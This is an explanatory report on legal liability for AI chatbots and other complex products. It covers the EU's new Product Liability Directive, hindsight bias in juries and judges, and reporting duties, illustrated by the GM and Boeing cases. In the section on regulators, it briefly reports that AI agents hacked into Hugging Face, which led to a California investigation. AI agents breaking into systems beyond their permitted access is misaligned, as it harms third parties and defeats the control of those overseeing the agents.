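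This reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a court must first decide what counts as a malfunction. Chatbots are supposed to produce varied text, so a malfunction is harder to identify than when a bottle explodes. A wrong insulin dose is clearly a failure, but it is much less clear at what point months of sympathetic replies to someone with a delusion become a failure. The company can also nearly always suggest another cause, because each answer depends on what the user typed.

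Many chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a question produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that an expert asks it 1,000 times without seeing that answer is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

A company cannot disprove a user's account by failing to reproduce a chatbot's dangerous answer. If an expert does reproduce it once, that proves the chatbot could have given the answer, but not that the user received it. A saved conversation would establish what the chatbot wrote. But measuring how often it writes such answers requires the same version of the model, with the same instructions and settings, so the company may need to preserve the model as well as the messages.

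### The European approach

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier to sue over products that are hard to explain. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, specify that this includes software accessed through the cloud and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers. This leaves little room for OpenAI's argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases that ChatGPT is a service and not a product.

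The recitals also exclude "information", which could matter for chatbots. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held under the previous directive that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that its chatbot's answers are also information. A claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that generates them. No court has yet settled this under the new directive.

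Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Foreseeable use includes mistakes by users who are not concentrating. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe.

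Under Article 9, if a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present complex material in an understandable form, or to compile a new document from its records. This is a big change in countries where litigants had few ways to obtain an opponent's files.

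Article 10 then lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in several situations:

| What happened or what the claimant proves | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
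| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A missing log can count as a breach of a safety rule only if another law requires the product to keep one, as some AI statutes do.

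The last row of the table matters most for AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes proof hard. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. This standard helps most in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. It would change less in the United States, where plaintiffs already have to show only that something is more likely than not.

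### Defects nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence in Article 11, a company escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. According to Hansard (1985), the record of Parliament, the British government supported the same defence in the 1985 directive because without it insurance costs could rise significantly and innovation could suffer. Ten years later, the government knew of no British case in which a company had used the defence (Hansard, 1995).

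In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the test depends on the most advanced knowledge in existence, not on industry practice or what the company actually knew. A carmaker could not meet it merely by showing that its software was state of the art, which is what Tesla argued in *Benavides*. But the knowledge must have been accessible. Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court in the case, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find.

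The defence may not cover a known risk, even if nobody can detect it in a particular product. *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001) concerned blood infected with hepatitis C at a time when no test could screen for the virus. The English judge rejected the defence because doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection. By the same reasoning, an AI company that has publicly acknowledged that its model sometimes gives dangerous answers could not defend itself by arguing that it was unable to predict which ones.

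Software companies usually keep control of their products after the sale, because the European Union's directive treats a manufacturer as in control for as long as it can supply updates. Article 11's defence for undiscoverable defects refers to scientific knowledge when the product was released "or" while the manufacturer controlled it, but one recital mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, a pump maker could not rely on what scientists knew at launch if later research would have revealed the fault while the maker could still update the pump. The maker also cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, caused it.

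### Where and when the rules apply

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. But if an update or continuous learning substantially changes a product, the law treats it as new from that point, so a chatbot released in 2025 could come under the new directive.

EU countries must pass laws implementing the new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as having finished by late summer. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still counted Lithuania as unfinished in November, although its parliament had adopted an act in June. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Sweden's proposed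 law would start on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Claimants generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in late countries they may have to rely on the old law for a while.

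National laws also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the development risk defence, while Hungary limits it for medicines. Finland and Sweden propose an easier test than "excessive" difficulty. According to A&O Shearman, German courts can also order suppliers and regulators to disclose evidence, and can appoint an expert to examine source code or training data without initially showing it to the other side.

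Britain, outside the EU, still follows rules based on the 1985 directive. In October its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### One chatbot injury under both systems

Suppose a company releases a health chatbot in January 2027. A man with diabetes asks how much insulin to take, and the chatbot recommends 40 units when he needs 4. He takes them, collapses and suffers brain damage. He has a screenshot of the answer but not of his question, and the company says he must have typed the wrong figures.

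If he sues in an American federal court, the company may first dispute that its chatbot is a product. If he gets past that, a tenfold overdose looks like a malfunction, but a typing mistake could explain it just as well. The full conversation would settle the question. What happens if it is missing depends on when and why the company deleted it:

- If routine deletion removed it before the company had reason to expect a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) gives him no remedy.
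- If his lawyer had already written to the company and nobody remembered to stop the deletion, the judge can tell jurors about the loss but cannot tell them to presume that the conversation was unfavourable.
- If a manager let the deletion continue to get rid of the conversation, the judge can let jurors presume that it would have hurt the company's case, and they could conclude that he typed the right figures.

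If he sues in Germany, his screenshot and hospital records probably make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to hand over the conversation and its dosing tests, with an explanation of the results. If the company has this evidence but does not disclose it, the court presumes a defect, and he does not have to prove why the company withheld it.

The German outcome is less clear if the conversation no longer exists, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal. The man could argue that the overdose was an obvious malfunction, or that a defect is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the chatbot is so complex. If the court then presumed a defect, the company might rebut that presumption with tests in which the chatbot never gave a tenfold dose to anyone who typed correct figures. The court could reduce the man's compensation if he carelessly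 ignored a warning to check every dose with a doctor.

The company's knowledge matters much less in Germany. An internal memo about dosing errors could help an American plaintiff win punitive damages, but the German claimant does not need it to win compensation, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

### Do the presumptions punish complexity?

Companies object that they may have to pay damages because their products are hard to explain, not because the products are dangerous. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that the directive's presumptions might significantly erode the principle that claimants must prove their case.

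Presuming causation when technical proof is missing could sometimes discourage safer products. Suppose a pump that follows simple rules causes 20 collapses a year among a million patients, while one that uses machine learning causes 10 among another million. In each group, another 30 patients collapse for unrelated reasons. The simple pump's maker can show which collapses the pump caused, so it pays compensation for 20. If courts presumed that the learned software had caused every collapse among its users, its maker would pay for 40, twice as many, even though its pump is safer.

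Article 10 does not go that far. The software causes only 10 of the 40 collapses among users of the safer pump, or 25%, so a patient who can prove only that they collapsed has not shown that a defect was likely. They would need more evidence, such as a dose that did not match the sensor reading. But the directive does not define "likely" with a number. If a court accepted 25%, it would create the problem companies fear.

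The main argument for the presumptions is that patients can do nothing about the system's complexity. *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) argues that disclosure shifts some of the investigation onto those best placed to do it. The pump maker chose to use machine learning, and it can store every reading and dose, keep old versions of the software and add a simple cut-off. With good records, the maker might show that its pump caused only 10 of the 40 collapses.

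The argument for this presumption is strongest when records are missing, because logs are usually cheap to keep. If the company has disclosed everything and still cannot explain the result, the argument is weaker and the presumption works more like insurance. The company pays for the harm despite the uncertainty because it sells the product and can spread the cost among its customers. That may be fair, but a judgment reached this way is poor evidence that the company ignored a known danger.

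## How jurors and judges weigh evidence of known risk

The law requires jurors to judge managers by what they could have known at the time, even though the jurors know what happened afterward. For example, jurors who read an engineer's memo about an insulin pump's sensor may know that a patient later collapsed, but when the engineer wrote it, nobody knew whether that would happen. Psychologists have run experiments to test how well people can set aside what they learned later.

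### Reading a warning after the harm

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff gave some students no outcome and told each of the others that one of the four had happened, varying which one. Hearing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When 80 other students tried to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average gap was still 9.2 points.

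The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was. Those who were told that the British had won gave the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" an average of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 from those who weren't told the outcome. This effect may matter more in a lawsuit than the shift in probabilities. Once a sensor has failed, a memo about it can look like the most important document in the company's files, even if it arrived among hundreds of memos about faults that never hurt anyone.

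Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's results have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful study, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants. Its effect size was 0.60, so a typical person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who did not. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and their pooled effect of 0.12 corresponds to only about 55%. Experiments that use short passages about obscure events may therefore be a poor guide to how strong the bias is in court.

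Some of the shift is also reasonable. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, points out that an outcome can be legitimate evidence of how likely it was. Suppose jurors initially think the yearly chance of a mass overdose from the pump is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If one happens in the first year, the higher figure becomes 100 times as likely as the lower one, so jurors' confidence in the higher figure should rise from 50% to 99%. The overdose is good evidence of how dangerous the pump was, but the managers did not have that evidence when they released the pump, so jurors should not use it to decide what the managers could have foreseen.

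### One flood, judged twice

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias with Learned Hand's formula. They asked 76 Stanford undergraduates whether the city of Duluth should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter, in case ice or a loose boat got stuck under it and caused a flood. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring the operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood, which the students had to estimate, was above 10%.

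In an experiment, one group acted as a planning committee before any flood, and another acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a bakery. Both heard about 30 minutes of nearly identical testimony from the same actors. The evidence included a city memo that warned of flooding and recommended considering a winter operator, but an official called the engineer presenting it overzealous. Only 24% of the committee members wanted to hire the operator, while 58% of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one.

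A third group heard a judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. These instructions made almost no difference, and 56% of the group still held the city liable. In earlier studies where this technique had worked, participants had to write down reasons for other outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that a verdict form could require jurors to do the same.

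The experiment does not show which group was right. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. People may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. The students were also few, decided alone and received no instruction on the burden of proof. Even so, most of those in the committee's position thought the city could reasonably decline to follow the memo, while most of those in the jury's position thought the same decision was negligent.

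### Are judges better at it?

In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges and found that hindsight significantly affected them too. The judges read about a prisoner who had appealed against a penalty for filing a baseless lawsuit. The researchers told each judge one of three results (the appeal court had upheld the penalty, cancelled it or ordered a lighter one), then asked which had been most likely. If hearing the result had no effect, the shares of judges in each group who chose the result they had heard would add up to about 100%. *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), by the same researchers, reports that they added up to 172%. Part of this effect may be sensible, since judges can learn something about how appeal courts think from an appeal court's decision.

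Judges did much better in another experiment, on whether a police officer had good enough grounds to search a car. Of the judges who did not know what the search would find, 23.9% thought the grounds were sufficient, compared with 27.7% of those who knew it had turned up drugs and a murder weapon. Chance could easily explain the difference. *Blinking on the Bench* suggests that the detailed law on searches made judges reason step by step. If so, a vague standard such as "reasonable care" should protect them less from being swayed by the outcome.

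Results from Germany support that concern. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave 84 judges a negligence case but told only some of them the outcome. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, judges who knew the outcome found the specific harm that occurred more foreseeable, though not harm in general, and were more likely to find negligence. Hindsight may therefore make a vague warning look as if it had predicted the specific accident.

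Researchers disagree about why hindsight bias occurs. *Blinking on the Bench* treats it as an error of intuition that careful thought can correct. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that careful thought causes it, because people who work hard to explain an accident concentrate on the facts that led to it. On their view, a long trial about the causes of an accident could make the bias worse unless the judge also has to consider how the same facts could have ended harmlessly.

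Judges also struggle with the base-rate problem that makes automated flags hard to interpret. The magistrate judges read about a warehouse where workers secured one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel had a 90% chance of falling, and a properly secured one had a 1% chance. If a barrel fell, the chance that someone had been careless was

(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.3%.

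About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%. Roughly as many chose 76 to 100%.

Judges may also be biased against new technology. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports that 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for an accident in identical circumstances. This does not show how judges would treat a carmaker's internal warnings, but it suggests that companies such as Tesla may start at a disadvantage when the evidence is otherwise even.

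### Do jurors punish a company for doing the sums?

Economist Kip Viscusi has long argued that jurors punish companies for analysing risks. A leading example is a South Carolina case over the death of Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old who was thrown from a Chrysler minivan when its rear door opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch that would have cost $100,000 for tooling plus 50 cents a vehicle. A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which a federal appeals court threw out in 2001. Viscusi points out that jurors are likely to compare the 50 cents with one child's death. To apply Hand's formula, they would have to compare the latch's cost across every vehicle with all the harm it was likely to prevent.

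For *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a car accident case. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the value of the lives it would save, and decided against the improvement. Mock jurors punished these companies more, even when the analysis followed the methods that government regulators use. They also imposed larger penalties on companies that put a higher value on life.

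That last result is odd because valuing lives more highly makes a company more willing to pay for safety. The number itself may have influenced the jurors, an effect called anchoring. *Blinking on the Bench* describes an experiment in which judges set compensation for a man who lost his arm. Their average award was $808,000, but it rose to $2.21 million among judges who heard that the man's lawyer had demanded $10 million in settlement talks.

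In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi, MacCoun accepts the results but questions the explanation. Every participant knew about the same accident, so hindsight bias cannot explain why they punished some companies more than others. MacCoun suggests that ordinary people's ideas of blame may differ from economists', and that many people think it worse to calculate the risk of a death and accept it than never to consider it.

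The jurors' view has some basis in law, since punitive damages often depend on conscious disregard of a danger and a written analysis proves the company was aware of it. But Hand's formula does not require a precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent, so if the company's analysis is correct, the company has not been negligent, let alone reckless. Jurors who punish it anyway are rejecting the formula, and they may be right to do so if the company set too low a value on lives. The analysis can help the company only if its figures are defensible.

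Using a defensible figure for the value of a life can change a safety decision. U.S. transport regulators used $9.1 million in 2013, based on the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each receive $910 for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the total is $9.1 million for one expected death. Compensation awards are often far smaller because they mainly replace lost earnings. Suppose a $2 million cut-off on the pump would prevent one expected death. A company that valued a life at $1 million would leave it out, while one that used the regulators' figure would fit it.

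### What mock juries leave out

Viscusi's participants answered a survey about a written scenario, without hearing witnesses or lawyers attack or defend the company's figures. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that awards changed with the way the economic analysis was presented, so a good lawyer might reduce the effect for the defence or increase it for the plaintiff. Exxon, which was fighting a huge punitive award over an oil spill, funded much of a wider research programme on punitive damages in which Viscusi took part, which is a reason to look for independent replication.

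Experiments like these can show that a bias exists, but MacCoun argues that they cannot show how large it is in real trials. They also usually test individuals rather than groups. Groups seem somewhat less prone to hindsight bias, because one juror may mention a possibility that the others missed. But when researchers in the Exxon-funded programme studied more than 600 mock juries, deliberation tended to raise punitive awards.

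The same problem affects claims that judges are better than jurors. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer mistakes than members of the public, who erred most when a large loss was very unlikely, as it is with many hard-to-evaluate systems. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticised a related comparison by Viscusi and Reid Hastie. According to MacCoun, Lempert argued that judges and jurors showed about the same hindsight bias after allowing for differences in how the researchers had tested them.

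Researchers could learn more by randomly varying the procedure in real trials, but *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* notes that such experiments are rare because they need a court's cooperation and close monitoring. Most lawsuits settle, so what lawyers expect juries to do can matter more than what juries do.

### Does this discourage safety research?

Many companies worry that studying a danger will help someone sue them. The argument that courts should therefore be careful with internal research has four premises:

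1. Research into a danger creates records that plaintiffs can obtain.
2. Those records raise the company's expected legal costs by more than the research lowers them.
3. Companies respond by studying less or writing less down.
4. More people get hurt as a result.

Discovery makes the first premise true. The claim about legal costs is only sometimes true, because research also lets a company fix a fault before it injures anyone. For example, the $50,000 hot-room test of the pump would prevent $1 million of harm on average. If the company would have had to pay for that harm and the fault is cheap to fix, the test also saves it money. But suppose the test also has a 30% chance of an unclear result that suggests no fix but adds $4 million to the company's expected punitive damages. That risk costs the company $1.2 million on average, so a company concerned only with money would skip the test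 even though it was worth doing.

Companies therefore have more reason to avoid research when the results will be ambiguous, the fix is expensive or the product has already hurt people than when the results will clearly show a fault that is cheap to fix. The first three conditions are common with social media and chatbots.

A company can also be at fault for not knowing about a risk, if it was negligent or wilfully blind. This reduces the incentive to avoid researching risks but doesn't remove it, because a company usually pays less for negligence than for ignoring a danger it knew about.

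Companies can also use records of careful work in their defence. In *Behind the Curtain*, an October column on AI companies, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation" and expect company lawyers to discourage it. They also note that AI developers can point to their warnings and their efforts to protect users. Viscusi's results cast doubt on this defence, but he tested cases in which a company analysed a safety improvement and then rejected it. Jurors may be much kinder to a company whose research led to a fix.

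### Have companies cut back?

General Motors is the best-documented example of a company restricting how openly its staff discussed safety risks. A faulty ignition switch in several models caused at least 13 deaths, and in 2014 the company paid a $35 million fine for failing to report the problem. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, notes that GM had told staff to avoid certain words, including "defect". Staff also described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done but nobody intended to do it. A 315-page report that GM commissioned mentioned no systematic safety study of the switch.

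Viscusi argues that GM, Ford and Chrysler did detailed risk analyses in the 1970s and 1980s and stopped after juries and the press punished the companies. GM's list of forbidden words is good evidence that it restricted what its staff wrote, but much weaker evidence that lawsuits ended the analyses, because a company may neglect safety for many other reasons, including cost and bureaucracy.

The evidence about Meta is mainly disputed accounts. In September 2025 two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted research into harm to children in virtual reality. Meta rejected the claims and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality business since the start of 2022. Both accounts could be true, since lawyers can approve many studies while narrowing the most sensitive ones. Under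 the crime-fraud exception, a Washington judge ordered Meta to disclose communications about lawyers' advice to researchers, and those communications may provide better evidence.

*Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* (Eberly) reports renewed concern, following the 2026 verdicts against Meta, that AI companies will study their models' technical behaviour but avoid studying how the models affect users, especially children. The article does not identify a study that a company cancelled because of the verdicts.

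Broader data suggest that spending on product research varies with the amount of liability. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) describes work with Michael Moore in which industries with higher liability costs spent more on this research, but spending fell when those costs became very high relative to sales. Viscusi cautions that it is hard to separate cause from effect. Spending on new products is also different from spending on research into whether existing ones hurt people.

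### Partial remedies

The law already protects some safety work. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, so a pump maker can add a cut-off after an accident without giving plaintiffs proof of either. The protection is narrow. Plaintiffs can still use the improvement as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that it was possible if the company denies this. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the rule did not cover an investigation after an accident. California does not apply its own version of the rule to strict liability claims.

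A privilege for self-critical analysis would keep a company's reviews of its own conduct out of court. A federal judge recognised one for a hospital's staff meetings in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), but most courts have since refused to extend it to companies' safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court said companies already have good reasons to carry out such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits.

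Courts seem right to be cautious about a broad privilege for companies' internal safety research. If one had covered Meta's surveys, New Mexico could not have compared them with what the company told the public. A 2005 federal law on patient safety offers a narrower model. It protects analyses that hospitals send to approved safety organisations, but not the original medical records. Reporting duties take the opposite approach by requiring a company to run tests and report the results, so it cannot protect itself by staying ignorant. But these duties work only for dangers that someone has thought to include.

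Splitting a trial into phases can keep some evidence away from decisions it should not affect. In a strict liability case, jurors could decide whether the pump was defective before they see emails about what managers believed. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a more radical version, in which jurors would judge the precautions without knowing that anyone had been hurt. They knew of no precedent for this, and jurors would probably guess that someone had been hurt. It would be easier to hide the outcome from an expert, who could review the pump's files as they stood on the day of release. Hiding the outcome would not work for an accident as famous as the *Titan*'s.

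Excluding evidence may achieve less when a judge decides the case alone. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* that judges struggled to disregard information they were not supposed to use.

Viscusi (2015) proposes legal protection against punitive damages imposed simply because a company analysed a risk. If the protection covered only that, jurors could still see the analysis and punish the company for using bad figures or ignoring its own results. But telling jurors about the rule might not be enough, because mock jurors in one of Viscusi's 2002 experiments were unable or unwilling to follow model instructions on punitive damages. The trial judge would probably have to enforce the rule by reviewing the award.

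## How regulators and prosecutors establish what a company knew

Injured people usually have to sue before they can see a company's files. Regulators and prosecutors can demand the files before bringing a case, and the law often requires a company to report a danger without being asked. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate because it suspects a violation, or merely because it wants assurance that there isn't one. A company can object that a demand is too broad, and privilege protects its lawyers' advice. But unlike a person, a company cannot withhold records because they would incriminate it.

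California opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, and served a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested experimental models without the safeguards needed to protect the public, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem all major AI labs face.

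Regulators also employ engineers and statisticians, and they receive data from a whole industry. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can compare complaints about one company's insulin pumps with complaints about its rivals' pumps, while the lawyers for a single patient see only that company's files.

A company that knowingly gives a federal agency false information, or conceals an important fact from it, can be guilty of a crime even if its product is safe. Prosecutors then have to prove that someone knew a statement was false or incomplete, which is often easier than proving what managers believed about an uncertain danger.

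### How a deadline produces a date

Lawyers in an injury suit can argue for weeks about when a company "knew" of a fault. A reporting rule narrows the argument by defining what information triggers the deadline for reporting.

| Product | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours, though an unsure company can usually investigate for up to 10 working days first |
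| Cars | The maker determines that a safety defect exists | Five working days |
| Driverless cars, under the 2023 rules | Notice of certain crashes | One day, with an update on the tenth |
| Medical devices | Information suggesting that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Usually 30 days |

Suppose someone on the pump maker's helpline learns on 1 June that a patient nearly died after an overdose. The FDA's rule generally treats the company as aware once any employee is, so the report is due by 1 July. A report filed on 1 September is 62 days late, and the company cannot excuse the delay by showing that the helpline never told the engineers. Filing the report does not count as admitting that the pump caused the overdose, so the company has one less reason to withhold it.

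The reporting deadline for cars is easier to manipulate, because it runs from the carmaker's own conclusion that a defect exists. A carmaker could delay the deadline by putting off the meeting at which it would "determine" this. In *United States v. General Motors* (1983), a federal judge held that the duty to report also arises when the company should have determined that its cars were defective. The Consumer Product Safety Commission similarly treats a company as knowing what a reasonable company would know. Both rules bring back constructive knowledge, and with it some of the dispute over when the duty began.

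Failing to report can be easier to prove than fraud. In 2023 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted two executives of failing to report a hazard in the Gree dehumidifiers they sold, some of which had caught fire. The jury acquitted them of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by deception.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

Different departments at General Motors had facts about a deadly fault years before anyone put them together. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models turned too easily and could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine and could prevent the front airbags from inflating.

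Engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the ignition switch was below GM's specification, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. The engineer in charge approved it anyway. When drivers and journalists reported stalls in 2004 and 2005, GM decided the switch was not a safety problem. It rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, and sent dealers advice for drivers instead.

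The staff handling these complaints treated a stall as an inconvenience and did not consider that turning off the power also disabled the airbags. Colleagues investigating airbag failures did not at first suspect the switch. GM had a committee that should have caught this. The committee brought together engineers from different vehicle systems so that they could recognise when a problem in one affected another (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*).

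Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, led the inquiry that GM commissioned after it recalled the cars in 2014. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes his finding that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees", although he could not identify anyone who had made the decision. According to Insurance Journal (2014), he described how a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints in a company car park and how lawyers failed to act on warnings about punitive damages. He found no deliberate cover-up. GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice-president and a senior lawyer.

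The inquiry interviewed more than 230 people and examined 41 million documents, access that few plaintiffs get. But Valukas was chairman of a law firm that already worked for GM. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that he had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to NHTSA, the car safety regulator. Those claims covered every kind of accident in the recalled cars, so they do not show that the switch caused 2,004 deaths and injuries, but they gave GM a large body of data in which to look for a pattern. Lawyers for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt, said that documents from discovery contradicted the finding of no cover-up, according to the ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue*.

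In September 2015 GM signed a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps its promises. GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor. It admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and had misled consumers.

The charges covered the period from spring 2012 to February 2014. By spring 2012, GM's investigators had linked the switch to airbags that failed to inflate and knew of fatal crashes in which it might have played a part. Some supervisors and lawyers knew too. Prosecutors could therefore point to particular people who understood the danger, and did not need the collective knowledge doctrine, which adds together what separate employees knew. They could also show that GM took about 20 months to report the defect, when the law allowed five working days.

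The delay looked worse than slowness because staff also kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, and GM assured NHTSA at least twice that it dealt promptly with safety problems. Valukas could still be right that nobody at the top had organised a cover-up, because the settlement attributes the delay to certain employees who managed recalls.

Prosecutors chose 2012 as the starting date, which left a decade out of the criminal case. GM's admission about 2012 would be of limited help to a driver hurt in 2008, who would have to show that a reasonable company would have connected the facts earlier. Prosecutors charged no individuals, and a judge dismissed the case against GM in 2018 after the company completed the agreement.

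### Boeing and the pilot's messages

The Boeing case depended on what one named employee knew and intended. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided how much training pilots would need to move to the MAX from older 737s. Boeing wanted to avoid a requirement for simulator training, which costs airlines money. The FAA group believed that MCAS would operate only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, but Boeing had expanded it to work at much lower speeds.

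On 15 November 2016, Forkner told a colleague in a chat that MCAS now operated at low speed and was "running rampant" in the simulator. He added, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. In January 2017, Forkner reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from its report on pilot training. The final report, published that July, did not mention MCAS.

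In January 2021 Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement on a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. The agreement totaled just over $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for victims' families. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group. Under *respondeat superior*, their conduct was enough to make the company criminally liable.

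Prosecutors charged Forkner that October. The judge threw out two of the six counts before trial. On 23 March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him of the other four, all for wire fraud.

The jurors did not explain their verdict, but the chat has obvious weaknesses as proof of a crime. Forkner wrote "I basically lied to the regulators", which sounded like a confession in newspaper headlines, but his next word was "unknowingly". That means he had said something false while believing it was true, which is not fraud. The defence also argued that he was describing an erratic simulator and that Boeing's engineers had never properly told him how MCAS had changed.

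Prosecutors had a better argument about what happened afterwards. They said that Forkner knew the truth from the day of the chat and kept it from the FAA to save Boeing money. The chat is strong evidence that he knew, because it is specific and he wrote it two months before asking the FAA to delete MCAS. It doesn't show why he then kept quiet. He might have meant to deceive, assumed that Boeing's engineers had told the FAA, or failed to see that the change mattered for training.

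To convict Forkner of wire fraud, prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he meant to cheat airlines out of money, so proving that he misled a regulator was not enough. A civil jury deciding whether Boeing had negligently left the FAA uninformed could have found against the company based on the same chat.

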